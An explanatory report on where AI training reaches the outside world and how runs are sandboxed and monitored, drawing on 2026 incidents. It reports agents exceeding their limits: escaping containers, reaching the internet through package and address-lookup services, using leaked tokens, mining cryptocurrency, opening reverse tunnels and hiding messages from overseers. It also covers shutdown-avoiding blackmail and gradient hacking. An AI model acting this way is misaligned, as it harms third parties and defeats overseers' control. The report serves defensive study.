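# Where in training an AI model's actions reach the world, and how its runs are monitored

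## Training stages and what counts as acting on the world

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, first on existing text and later on tasks that the model attempts and software scores. In many of these later tasks, the model can also write commands that other software carries out, so it can act on computer systems well before any customer has access to it. This raises the questions of at what point a model's output changes anything beyond the computer that trains it, and who would notice. These questions became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) later investigated the episode on OpenAI's premises.

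### From pretraining to internal use

In pretraining, a model predicts the next piece of text in a very large number of documents, and the training software adjusts the model's weights according to how wrong each prediction was. In text-only fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on example answers, or on scores that people or programs give to the answers it writes.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of this training takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computer that runs the model's code and should have no effect on other systems. Other RL tasks, such as web research, require internet access or live tools, which the developer gives the model.

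Capability tests then measure what the model can do, often with its usual safeguards switched off. Finally, the developer's staff use the model internally for their work, often before any public release.

In practice, training stages overlap and don't always follow a fixed order, so a stage is better understood as a set of working conditions than as a period of time. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and test and use them while training continues. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of RL for several new research models to May and June. According to the technical report OpenAI published alongside it, one of these models was already taking cybersecurity tests by 26 June, and the company didn't stop training related to that model until 25 July. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter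 of the research institute Epoch AI, found that developers also reuse successful RL attempts as training examples in "midtraining", a phase that comes before most RL.

### One rollout, step by step

The basic unit of the later stages is the rollout, or run, which is one complete attempt by a model at one task, including all its reasoning, tool calls and results. In an invented example, modelled on the bug-fixing tasks that Barber and Denain describe, the prompt asks the model to repair a calendar program that rejects 29 February. The model writes some reasoning (its chain of thought) and then a tool call, which is a command for other software to carry out. This one runs the program's tests. The harness, the software around the model, passes the command to the sandbox and returns the result, which is that one test fails. The model rewrites a line of the program with a second tool call, runs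 the tests again, sees them pass, and gives its final answer that the bug is fixed. The grader, the program or model that scores a rollout, then runs the tests itself and awards 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not.

The training environment consists of the task, the computer setup, the tools and the grader. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes about 280 such tasks, each in its own container (a lightweight sandbox) with no network connection.

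These terms are not standard across the field. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an attempt a trial and its record a transcript. It also separates the transcript from the outcome. An agent (a model using tools) may end a run by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database now contains a reservation. Likewise, in the calendar example, the program was changed by the tool call in the middle of the run, not by the final answer.

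Even that alteration was not an external effect, which is a change to, or access to, a system or person outside the environment set up for the task. The edited file was inside the sandbox and could be deleted with it. The same is true of many tasks that look far more consequential. Barber and Denain list training environments built around imitations of Airbnb, Excel and a Bloomberg terminal, where a model can click and type without touching the real service. The same click on the live Airbnb site would be an external effect, although the model's output would be identical. A reader therefore can't tell from a list of a model's commands alone whether they had an external effect, and also has to know what system or person they reached.

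The training software uses the score to adjust the model's weights. Typically the model attempts one task many times, and common RL methods compare the attempts. If 2 attempts out of 64 pass, the average score is about 0.03, so each passing attempt is about 0.97 above the average and each failing one about 0.03 below it. In the simplest version of the method, these differences determine how strongly the software pushes the weights toward or away from what the model wrote in each attempt. If all 64 attempts receive the same score, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The push applies to everything the model wrote in a passing attempt, so if it took an odd detour on the way to passing the test, the detour becomes more likely as well.

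### Four questions for every stage

We can compare the stages by asking whether any software executes the model's output, what that output can reach, whether anything persists after the run, and who or what reads the record.

A model can execute actions only once the developer connects it to a harness, which may happen well after RL begins. Most mathematics tasks need no tools, as Barber and Denain point out, so a model can go through a good deal of RL while producing only text for a grader to check.

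How far a model's actions reach depends on network settings, which vary, and a sandbox does not always block network access. Before July 2026, OpenAI gave its agents a computer with a command line, a browser and a way to install software packages. It kept some workloads offline and allowed others limited web access. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a system that sets network permissions for each task and can change them between phases of the task. *The Missing Half* (2026) notes that several open-source projects for RL on code use no sandbox, and that one available sandbox, SandboxFusion, allows network access by default.

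Settings can also fail to take effect. *Sandman* (2026), an account of a sandbox service for RL, reports a live check in which all six sandboxes labelled as cut off from the internet could reach it. Six sandboxes in one system say little about how common the fault is, but they do show that a label is poor evidence of isolation. The setup in *Arctic-SWE* (2026) includes a test for this: each sandbox tries at start-up to contact three internal addresses of cloud providers, and the rollout fails if any of them answers. (The test covers those addresses only, not the internet at large.)

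How long a run's effects last is separate from how far they reach, because a developer can delete a sandbox but not everything the run has left elsewhere. During training runs in May 2026, agents at OpenAI wrote notes into an internal service that supplied software packages to many sandboxes, and agents in other runs found and answered them. The notes never left the company, but they count as external effects because the service was outside any single task's environment.

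OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that went further. Staff asked an unreleased model to improve a public benchmark for training small language models and to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging tool. The benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the submission. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

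A grader reads at least the result of a rollout to measure success, while a monitor is a program or model that reads rollouts, or signals from them, and flags suspect behaviour. In mid-2026, monitors covered only some runs. OpenAI had them on many of its frontier RL runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the July tests. It has since made monitoring compulsory for RL and tests with tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July intrusion. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of test transcripts. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs for internet access that should not have existed.

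Seeing the record is not enough either. In late May, a team at OpenAI observed an agent using the improvised notes, along with instances of forbidden internet access, but the people who led the response to a related security incident on 5 July did not know what the notes meant.

The table below gives the usual arrangement at each stage, as far as developers have described it; individual tasks depart from it.

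| Stage | Does software execute the output? | What can it reach? | What persists after the run? | Who or what reads the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No | Nothing outside the training computers | The adjusted weights | Software that measures prediction error |
| Text-only fine-tuning | No | Only the people or programs that score it | The adjusted weights | Graders, sometimes human raters |
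| RL in a sandbox | Yes | Files and programs in the sandbox, often a package service | The adjusted weights; anything left on a shared service | A grader; on many runs, a monitor |
| RL with internet or live tools | Yes | Websites and services that the developer allows | The adjusted weights; any changes on outside systems | A grader; on many runs, a monitor |
| Capability tests | Yes, where the test involves tools | Anything from a sealed sandbox to the live internet | Any changes on other systems; normally no change to the weights | A grader; until mid-2026, often no monitor or only a later review of samples |
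| Internal use | Yes, where staff give the model tools | Company code, messages and machines, often the internet | The work itself, such as code and messages | The member of staff who set the task; often a monitor |

### Unintended effects, and effects through the weights

Some external effects are intended. When a developer gives a model a search tool and the model fetches a page, an outside server receives and answers a request, as the developer planned. Whether an effect is intended depends on what the developer meant to allow for that task, and a model can exceed those limits without getting past any barrier. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, someone had mistakenly left internet access open in another organisation's test environment, so no barrier kept the models from the internet. In the GitHub submission, by contrast, the model did get past a block.

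Agents can also use a permitted connection for a purpose that nobody approved. On 26 May 2026, agents in an OpenAI research workload, which had authorised web access through a controlled gateway, found other people's login tokens exposed online and used them to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI lists this as the earliest confirmed case of its agents writing a file to an external platform, and has found no link to the July intrusion.

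These cases need different remedies. A stronger sandbox helps against a model that looks for weaknesses, and checking the settings before each run would catch a connection left open by accident. Neither does much about the misuse of permitted access, for which the developer has to restrict what each request may do or have a monitor read the requests as they go out.

A training rollout can also affect the world after it ends, by changing the model's weights, even if it had no network connection. If a detour inside a sealed sandbox earns a high score, the model may repeat it in a test or in staff use, where it has more access. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, had started addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A developer can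 do this only if it notices the habit and still has a checkpoint from before the habit formed.

The notes that OpenAI's agents improvised also suggest an effect through the weights, though less conclusively. The existing notes disappeared when the company rebuilt its package service in early July. On 8 July, according to OpenAI, agents running a model that had trained while those notes were in circulation started a new exchange, this time by hiding messages in folder names. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of legitimate training in which agents collaborate through an official tool, and that rewards during RL then strengthened it. Its review of the training records found that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication became more frequent as training went on. But the company has not reported a comparison with a similar model trained without access to the notes, so the case for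 an effect through the weights rests on the timing and that upward trend.

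## Pretraining and training on text alone

During pretraining, a model sends no commands and writes no sentences, but it can affect the world later through the habits it learns from the text.

### A pretraining step

The training software first splits a document into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose that the document contains the sentence "The ship left the harbour at dawn". After processing the words up to "at", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. It might give "noon" 0.3 and "dawn" 0.2, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The loss, which measures the error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

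loss = −ln p(correct token) = −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61

A probability of 0.5 would have given a loss of 0.69, and complete certainty a loss of zero. This measure is the cross-entropy loss, and the software averages it over all N tokens in a batch of text:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

For each weight in the model, the software then calculates how quickly L would change if that weight alone rose slightly. These rates of change, or slopes, make up the gradient. In the simplest form of the method, gradient descent, the software moves each weight by a small multiple of its slope in the direction that lowers the loss. If the slope for one weight is 0.5 and the multiple (the learning rate) is 0.001, the weight falls by 0.0005. After the step, the model might give "dawn" a probability of 0.21 in the same place, and the software moves on to the next batch.

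To generate text from a model, software samples by picking a token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the input and repeating the process. Pretraining doesn't require sampling, because the document already contains the next token. In the example, the software supplies "dawn" as context for the next prediction, even though the model rated "noon" more likely. The model's predictions therefore never become part of its input, and no harness turns them into actions.

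No person reads the predictions either, and there are far too many to read. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights, small by current standards, on 500 billion tokens, with a prediction for every token. Max H, a commentator on AI forums, points out that a model can only output a probability distribution, and that the programmer decides what to do with it. In pretraining, the programmer uses it to calculate the loss.

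### Dispositions learned from text

Pretraining does no direct harm because nothing executes the model's output, but what the model learns can affect how it behaves later. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model that predicts text well has to learn how the people and characters in the text behave, and later training then selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. In one example, the researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about AI takeover. The researchers consider it extremely implausible that Claude's later training had encouraged this goal.

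Tice and colleagues tested the effect of such text directly. They pretrained four models that differed only in what the training data said about AI, then gave them thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned (for example, deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown). For two of the models, documents written by other AI systems made up about 1% of the data. These documents described AIs choosing well or badly in situations like those in one set of the test scenarios, while a second set had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before any later training.

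| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. The documents about bad behaviour added six percentage points on the matching questions and nothing on the others. Removing text about AI helped, but the filter removed both neutral discussion and hostile portrayals, so it is unclear which removal mattered.

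The benefit also persisted after fine-tuning on conversations and preferences. When the prompt asked for good behaviour, the model pretrained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary data. The model pretrained with bad examples also ended up behaving better than the ordinary one in this main experiment, although adding them only near the end of pretraining caused lasting harm. These were small models answering two-option questions, with one training run per data mix and no reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a frontier agent would misbehave.

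Anthropic has looked for the same effect in much larger models. In fictional test scenarios in 2025, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or had not covered such situations, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the lack of coverage was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training at the time was ordinary chat, while the tests gave the model tools. Misbehaviour was also more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories of AIs behaving admirably reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers report that gains of this kind lasted through later reinforcement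 learning.

Anthropic's public account went a little further. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as believing that the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil. The experiments fit that explanation but don't establish it, because they trained an existing model on good stories rather than pretraining a comparable model without the bad ones.

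It is also unclear how well such dispositions survive further training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, whereas behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust. But Kutasov and colleagues needed only 3 million tokens of chat to reduce the average rate of misbehaviour in three of their tests from 22% to about 1%. In these chats the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma and uses no tools, yet the training changed what the model did in tests where it had tools. Presumably, a flaw in text-only training could also become apparent only once the model can act. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had greatly reduced the original blackmail behaviour but had found other failures in models acting as agents.

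### Model-written text, checkpoints and raters

A model's output can also shape another model when developers train on it. Tice and colleagues had six models write almost 15 million documents for their experiment. In the Anthropic study, Claude wrote the dilemma chats and then revised its own answers. When the researchers left out that revision, the trained model's rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Nothing executed this text, yet small differences in how a model wrote it had large effects on the model trained on it. No team can read 15 million documents, so developers have to check such data with software or by sampling.

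Documents about how a model behaves during testing deserve particular care. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints (optional labels in Python code) only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may want to filter out detailed discussions of how monitors read a model's chain of thought, since these could help a model work out when its reasoning is being monitored.

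Through checkpoints, a model can affect the world outside the training run more directly. Claude 4, for example, was the first model family for which Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment during training. In such a test, the model produces text that a person or program reads. If the test involves no tools, that text can affect only its readers and what they do next.

In fine-tuning with human feedback, human raters routinely read the model's outputs, typically comparing two answers to the same prompt and choosing the better one. A preference model learns to predict their choices, and the training software uses its scores to make well-rated answers more likely. Raters see only a fraction of the answers, but those answers reach people outside the training computers. A rater might believe a false claim or copy faulty code onto a work machine. Such effects are likely to be small as long as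 raters only give scores, but they grow as the model becomes more persuasive and as raters can do more.

Training also uses the ratings to update the weights. If a wrong answer convinces the raters, training makes similar answers more likely, and the model learns to produce what looks right to them. The preference model can add further errors. When Kutasov and colleagues used one to select training examples for the dilemma tests, the result was worse than with a filter that only removed examples of misbehaviour. That filter had achieved little, reducing misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated about what good behaviour looks like in such situations.

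### Whether a model could be dangerous without tools

Some people argue that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even if it had no tools and its output wasn't connected to anything. It might manipulate the people who read its answers, exploit the physical side effects of its computation, or influence its own training. Ordinary pretraining has no readers to manipulate. The idea that a model could control its hardware through the pattern of its calculations remains speculation. Researchers have studied influence over training in much more detail.

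*Gradient hacking* (2019), a forum post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes a model that has its own goal and behaves so that gradient descent doesn't change it. For example, the model could check whether its goal is intact and perform terribly if it isn't. The training software calculates the slope of the loss for each weight while holding all the others fixed, so any change to the goal would seem to raise the loss. Hubinger worried mainly about a developer who can detect deceptive reasoning but has the resources to look for it only once, after training. By then, the model might have steered itself into a form that still behaves badly but no longer reasons about deception. He proposes running the detection tools throughout training.

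For this to happen in pretraining, the weights would have to contain something with a goal other than predicting text. It would also have to know that it is in training, make its performance depend on the goal, and preserve that dependence as gradient descent updates the weights. None of these premises has strong evidence. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model has any agency beyond the characters it simulates. A model can certainly learn from documents how training works, but it would have to use that knowledge while predicting text someone else wrote. With no chance to write notes to itself, it would have to fit the whole scheme into the single pass of computation behind each prediction. Max H, writing about models of the GPT-4 generation, doubts that one pass has room for anything that deserves to be called a motivational system.

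The most detailed objection comes from *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay by the AI safety company Conjecture. It argues that gradient descent adjusts every weight at once, including the weights that carry out the check. Gradient descent also responds only to the slope at the model's current position, so a collapse further away does not affect its steps. If a step does trigger the collapse, later steps remove its cause. The essay admits some loopholes in practice. For instance, engineers cap the size of updates and average them over many examples, and the averaging might let harmful and helpful changes cancel out. The essay considers most of these loopholes easy to observe, with the averaging as the main exception.

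Hubinger replies, in a passage quoted in *Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021), that a deceptive model would already have a practically perfect loss, so nothing would push against its goal. This is a weaker claim, because such a model only has to survive training, not steer it. It also fits pretraining poorly, because the model could nearly always predict some text better, and this puts pressure on weights that serve another purpose to change.

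Attempts to build an example of gradient hacking have so far failed. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* reports that members of the open research group tried to construct one by hand and found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) draws on research into tamper resistance, in which developers try to make a model's safety properties survive further training. In one such method, developers optimise the weights for this purpose with full control over the data and training procedure, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning still undo the result. A model trying to resist training from the inside would have fewer means, so it should find the task harder. The post says that convincing evidence of gradient hacking is lacking, but it limits its conclusion to roughly human-level models under supervised fine-tuning and notes that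 better tamper-resistance methods may follow.

Gradient hacking is therefore a poor reason to treat today's pretraining runs as dangerous in themselves. *3 levels of threat obfuscation* (2023) ranks it as more damaging to safety research than ordinary deception, but less likely to appear in early transformative systems. But much of the case against gradient hacking being a threat depends on the model having no influence over its training data, which Conjecture notes is no longer true in reinforcement learning.

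## Reinforcement learning with code run in a sandbox

Reinforcement learning with tools is the first stage of training in which software routinely runs what the model writes. The sandbox should contain the effects, but in training runs at Alibaba and OpenAI it didn't, and agents made outside connections that their developers hadn't intended.

### From a command to a weight update

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a joint team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes one such system, which the team used to train ROME, an openly available model for programming and other multi-step tasks. Each programming task includes a prompt, instructions for setting up the computer environment, the commands that build and test the program, and the tests themselves.

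A rollout starts when the system creates a container from the recipe. A container is a set of programs and files that the operating system walls off from the rest of the machine. The model runs outside the container and exchanges only text with it. Suppose the model responds to the prompt with a command to install a missing library. The command runs in the container as if a programmer had typed it. It uses processor time, writes files and tries to open a network connection. If no rule blocks the connection, a server elsewhere receives a real request. The output returns to the model, which writes its next command. This exchange can last hundreds of seconds. The Alibaba team cites earlier measurements in which rollouts accounted for roughly 70% of the overall cost of RL.

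Developers can also have another language model make up the results of tool calls, so that no command runs, as Anthropic does in some of its safety tests. But RL on programming tasks generally involves real execution, because running code is the most reliable way to find out whether it works, and made-up test results are a poor basis for scoring a program.

After the last command, the grader runs the tests and produces a score. In the simplest methods, the weight update then has the same form as a pretraining step, multiplied by how good the attempt was:

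change in weights = η × (R − b) × gradient of Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | everything before it)

Here η is the learning rate, R is the score of this attempt, and b is the average score of all attempts at the same task. The sum covers the tokens the model wrote, including its commands, but not the sandbox's output. The Alibaba team uses a variant that assigns credit to whole chunks of an interaction rather than to single tokens. The formula has no term for what a command did to other systems, so those effects influence training only if the developer includes them in R.

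Alibaba's system regularly copies the updated weights to the machines that run the model, so new rollouts start with any habits the update strengthened. The system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. The team trained ROME on more than a million rollouts, some of them generated by other models. At that scale, an action that occurs in only one rollout in 100,000 will occur about ten times.

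### Layers of isolation

The container is a fairly weak first barrier. All containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to the hardware. A flaw in the kernel can let a program out of its container and onto the machine. A container specialist writes in iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* that "containers don't contain", and adds that one common countermeasure may make matters worse. On 19 July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's tests escaped a container this way, using a kernel flaw that was already public, and took full control of the machine.

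A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. To escape, a program usually has to break through the software that simulates the machine, which offers fewer points of attack than a shared kernel. Ordinary virtual machines are slow to start, so developers who need thousands of short-lived sandboxes often use a stripped-down version called a microVM. According to an assessment reported by The Stack, microVMs make an escape substantially harder but not impossible.

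Network rules determine which addresses a sandbox can contact. They work best when enforced from outside the sandbox, because a program that has taken over its own machine can switch off any rule enforced there. In Alibaba's design, a small intermediary program handles each sandbox's traffic and applies that sandbox's outbound rules. OpenAI reports that on 9 July, during its tests, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but separate outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent later got out through a service that those controls allowed it to use.

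Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a service accepts as proof of identity. They limit what a sandbox can do on the services it can contact. A cautious developer would give each run its own read-only credential, valid only for that run. At OpenAI, many sandboxes shared one credential for the package service, and agents could use it to upload files as well as download software. Sharing a credential also makes it harder to trace an action to a particular run.

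### Mining and a hidden tunnel in the training of ROME

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of rule violations from the servers used to train the model ROME, though the training metrics had given no warning. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured outbound rule or an intruder. But the violations recurred across several runs, with no clear pattern in time. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the records of the RL rollouts, it found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent itself had started the steps that led to the traffic.

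In one case, the agent opened a reverse tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. A reverse tunnel starts with a connection from inside the network, which someone outside can then use to get in, so a firewall that only blocks incoming connections doesn't stop it. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors that Alibaba had set aside for training. No prompt asked for either action, and the tasks didn't require them.

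The logs are good evidence that the agent's own tool calls caused the traffic, but it is much less clear why the agent made them. The team calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use under RL, which suggests that they served some further goal. Yet mining does nothing to make a program pass its tests, and the team's account of the episode quotes no reasoning by the model that would reveal a purpose. The account also doesn't compare the model's behaviour before and after RL, so it can't show that RL caused these actions. It doesn't give the number of affected rollouts or the amount mined, or explain how the traffic got past the outbound rules or whether those rules were already in force.

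The firewall could detect the episode because it inspected traffic, regardless of what the model had written about its plans or whether the rollout had earned a high score. But a firewall can't detect misuse that stays inside the sandbox, and in this case it couldn't show that an agent was responsible. The team had to compare two sets of records to find that out.

Afterwards the team built training examples in which an ordinary coding task tempts the agent to do something unsafe, such as changing protected system files, and included example solutions that avoid it. The team also tightened the restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' questions. All the published evidence comes from the team.

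### Why a package service leaves a way out

Most programs depend on packages, which are software that other people have written and published online. An agent that repairs or extends a program often has to install some. A developer can put every package in the container beforehand, as the guide *What Broke & Why* does for its offline tasks, but then the agent can't install anything the developer didn't foresee. Opening the sandbox to the internet would solve that problem but remove the isolation.

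Many organisations compromise by running an internal package service, which fetches packages from the public internet and keeps copies. The sandbox can contact only this service. Together, these individually reasonable connections form a path from the sandbox to the internet, so the isolation depends on the service fetching only what it should. A flaw in the service's software can turn it into a relay for any traffic. Even without a flaw, a service that accepts files from one sandbox and shows them to another connects runs that should be separate.

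OpenAI's research environment before July 2026 followed this design. Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container. Containers got packages through internal services, including Artifactory, a commercial product that OpenAI hosted itself, rather than directly from public package sites. OpenAI did this to reduce direct contact with the outside and make installation more reliable. Workloads that needed web pages could use a separate web cache under central controls. OpenAI describes the arrangement as a balance between security and usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time.

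The Stack notes that in the later Hugging Face intrusion, the agents escaped through a service OpenAI had deliberately given them access to, so sandbox design was not the main problem.

### The events of May and June 2026

The earliest known case of an agent writing an arbitrary file to the package service dates from 20 April. For many of the training environments in the RL runs that began in May and June, OpenAI had enabled neither internet access nor communication between agents.

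On 8 May, a training task asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet that referred to several files on Google Drive. The agent couldn't open them because it had no internet access, so the task was effectively impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended. After reasoning about the problem for a long time, the agent tried to get the package service to reach the internet on its behalf. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file on the service while trying.

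Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't get. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note on the package service naming the file and asking others to "upload if found!" On 13 May, other agents probing the service began to find such notes, and over time they added their own. The shared credential let them all do this without exploiting a flaw.

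By 26 May, agents had obtained internet access that OpenAI had not intended, again through the package service but this time by using a flaw in its software. OpenAI found no comparable flaw behind the notes, so repairing this one would not have prevented them. Removing the agents' ability to write files would have prevented the notes, but not necessarily the internet access.

The notes may have made the breach easier. OpenAI's report states that the agents relied partly on information they had exchanged in the notes, but its timeline dates the first evidence of agents explicitly sharing the technique to 26 June, a month later. So it is uncertain how much the notes contributed to the first unintended access, although they clearly helped spread the method afterwards. The timeline also records a confirmed two-way exchange between agents on a second copy of the service on 17 June.

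In both of the May tasks, an agent looked for another route when it couldn't get a file it needed. Each step had some connection to the assigned task, which makes the behaviour easier to understand than ROME's mining. The two cases also suggest that isolating a sandbox can lead agents to test its boundary when a task assumes access that the sandbox doesn't provide. OpenAI's later review found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one training run went on.

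This account comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own investigation. The independent inquiry by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (Redwood Research, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July and leaves out the earlier incidents from training. OpenAI does not report how many training rollouts reached the internet through the package service, so it is unclear whether this was rare or common.

### Containment after July 2026

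OpenAI's first repair closed the flaws it had found, but agents could still reach the package service, which was complex and connected to the outside. On 5 and 6 July, after the service had broken down under heavy agent activity, the company removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions it knew of and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents in the cybersecurity tests were using it to reach the internet again.

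After it discovered the link to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, OpenAI went much further, initially denying all outbound network access to these research sandboxes and eventually removing the package service from them. Anthropic had begun much of its hardening in April, before the July disclosures, and added to it during the summer. The table compares the main changes the two companies described in August.

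| Layer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code | Moved high-risk internal cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation |
| Network | Uses two separate layers of control for this code, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster | Blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default |
| Shared services | Isolates, restricts or replaces the services that sandboxes can still reach | Retired some shared internal services and requires services to verify each other's identity |
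| Standing access | Reduced standing privileges | Reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to sensitive systems |

If a network blocks traffic by default, forgetting to allow a connection breaks the task that needs it, and somebody is likely to notice. Forgetting to block a connection on a network that allows traffic by default leaves that connection open, perhaps unnoticed.

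Two network layers are safer than one mainly because both are unlikely to fail at once. If each layer fails to stop one escape attempt in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail only once in a million attempts. But if both layers allow traffic to the same shared service, an attempt that exploits a flaw in that service can get past both, and the second layer adds little. To address this, OpenAI's design also restricts the supporting services and prevents workloads from changing their own network boundaries. Its stated goal is that even if a whole cluster is taken over, few if any paths out should remain.

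These changes took time to reach every workload. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August that some training and tests of OpenAI's next model, Astra, met the new standards, but a significant number of workloads remained paused until the company upgraded their environments. Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most RL but was still holding back some high-risk environments for manual review.

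An incident on 20 September showed that the new controls still had a gap. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post using a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but the web proxy blocked the request. The agent then found that the service that looks up website addresses could reach the public internet, and used it to send questions to the chatbot. It first sent a test question, which returned the answer that Paris is the capital of France, and then sent 18 more, 14 of which contained clues from its task.

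As in May, the route was a supporting service that the sandbox needed for ordinary work. OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe enough to carry out, had assumed that the model couldn't access the live internet. The company afterwards added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. The two network layers it had described in August therefore either didn't cover address lookups or weren't fully in place for this run. OpenAI also paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

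Anthropic has reported no comparable escape from its own sandboxes. It ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model broke through the sandbox to reach outside resources it should not have reached. It did find that models had used various configuration errors, though none led to the compromise of an outside system. This is encouraging, but the review covered tests rather than RL rollouts, and it could find only escapes the monitors could recognise. Both companies now also use their own models to attack their sandboxes. Such attacks can reveal flaws, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a more skilled later model with more attempts would fail too.

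## Reinforcement learning with internet or live tools

In the sandbox escapes, agents made connections that their developers had tried to prevent. For some training tasks, developers deliberately give the model web access and then have to control what it sends.

### Why developers give models access

Developers train agents to research questions, use websites and work with current software because customers want agents that can do these things. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* describes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer. Team member Issa Fulford says they started from the uses they had in mind and designed training tasks to match. Her colleague Casey Chu says they gave the model all the tools and locked it "in a room" to experiment, without telling it when to use each one. The grader judges only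 the result, so nobody has to record a human demonstration of every click. OpenAI could run this training on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once.

A model learning by trial and error takes many wrong actions, and on a live site other people have to deal with them. Suppose a model's task is to book a table for four on Friday evening, and it attempts the task 64 times. If it uses the real booking site, a restaurant could receive up to 64 bookings, whereas the developer can delete any bookings made on an imitation of the site.

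### Levels of network access

Developers can avoid some of these effects by giving the model less than the live web. The table sets out four levels of access.

| Level | What answers the model's request | What can reach an outside system | What the training lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | A program or imitation website that the developer runs | Nothing, if the isolation holds | Anything the developer did not build |
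| Stored pages | Saved copies of real pages, usually with a search index | Nothing, if the isolation holds | Pages nobody saved, recent changes, most forms and logins |
| Live reading | The real website, through a gateway that should allow only reading | The request, including any text in its address | Forms and accounts |
| Live access with writing or logins | The real website | Messages, files, orders and changes to accounts | Very little |

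A service's name doesn't always reveal its level. OpenAI's web service for research runs could fetch live pages as well as stored ones, although it was called WebCache. In May 2026 it passed agents' logins and files on to a real website.

### Why reading is hard to separate from writing

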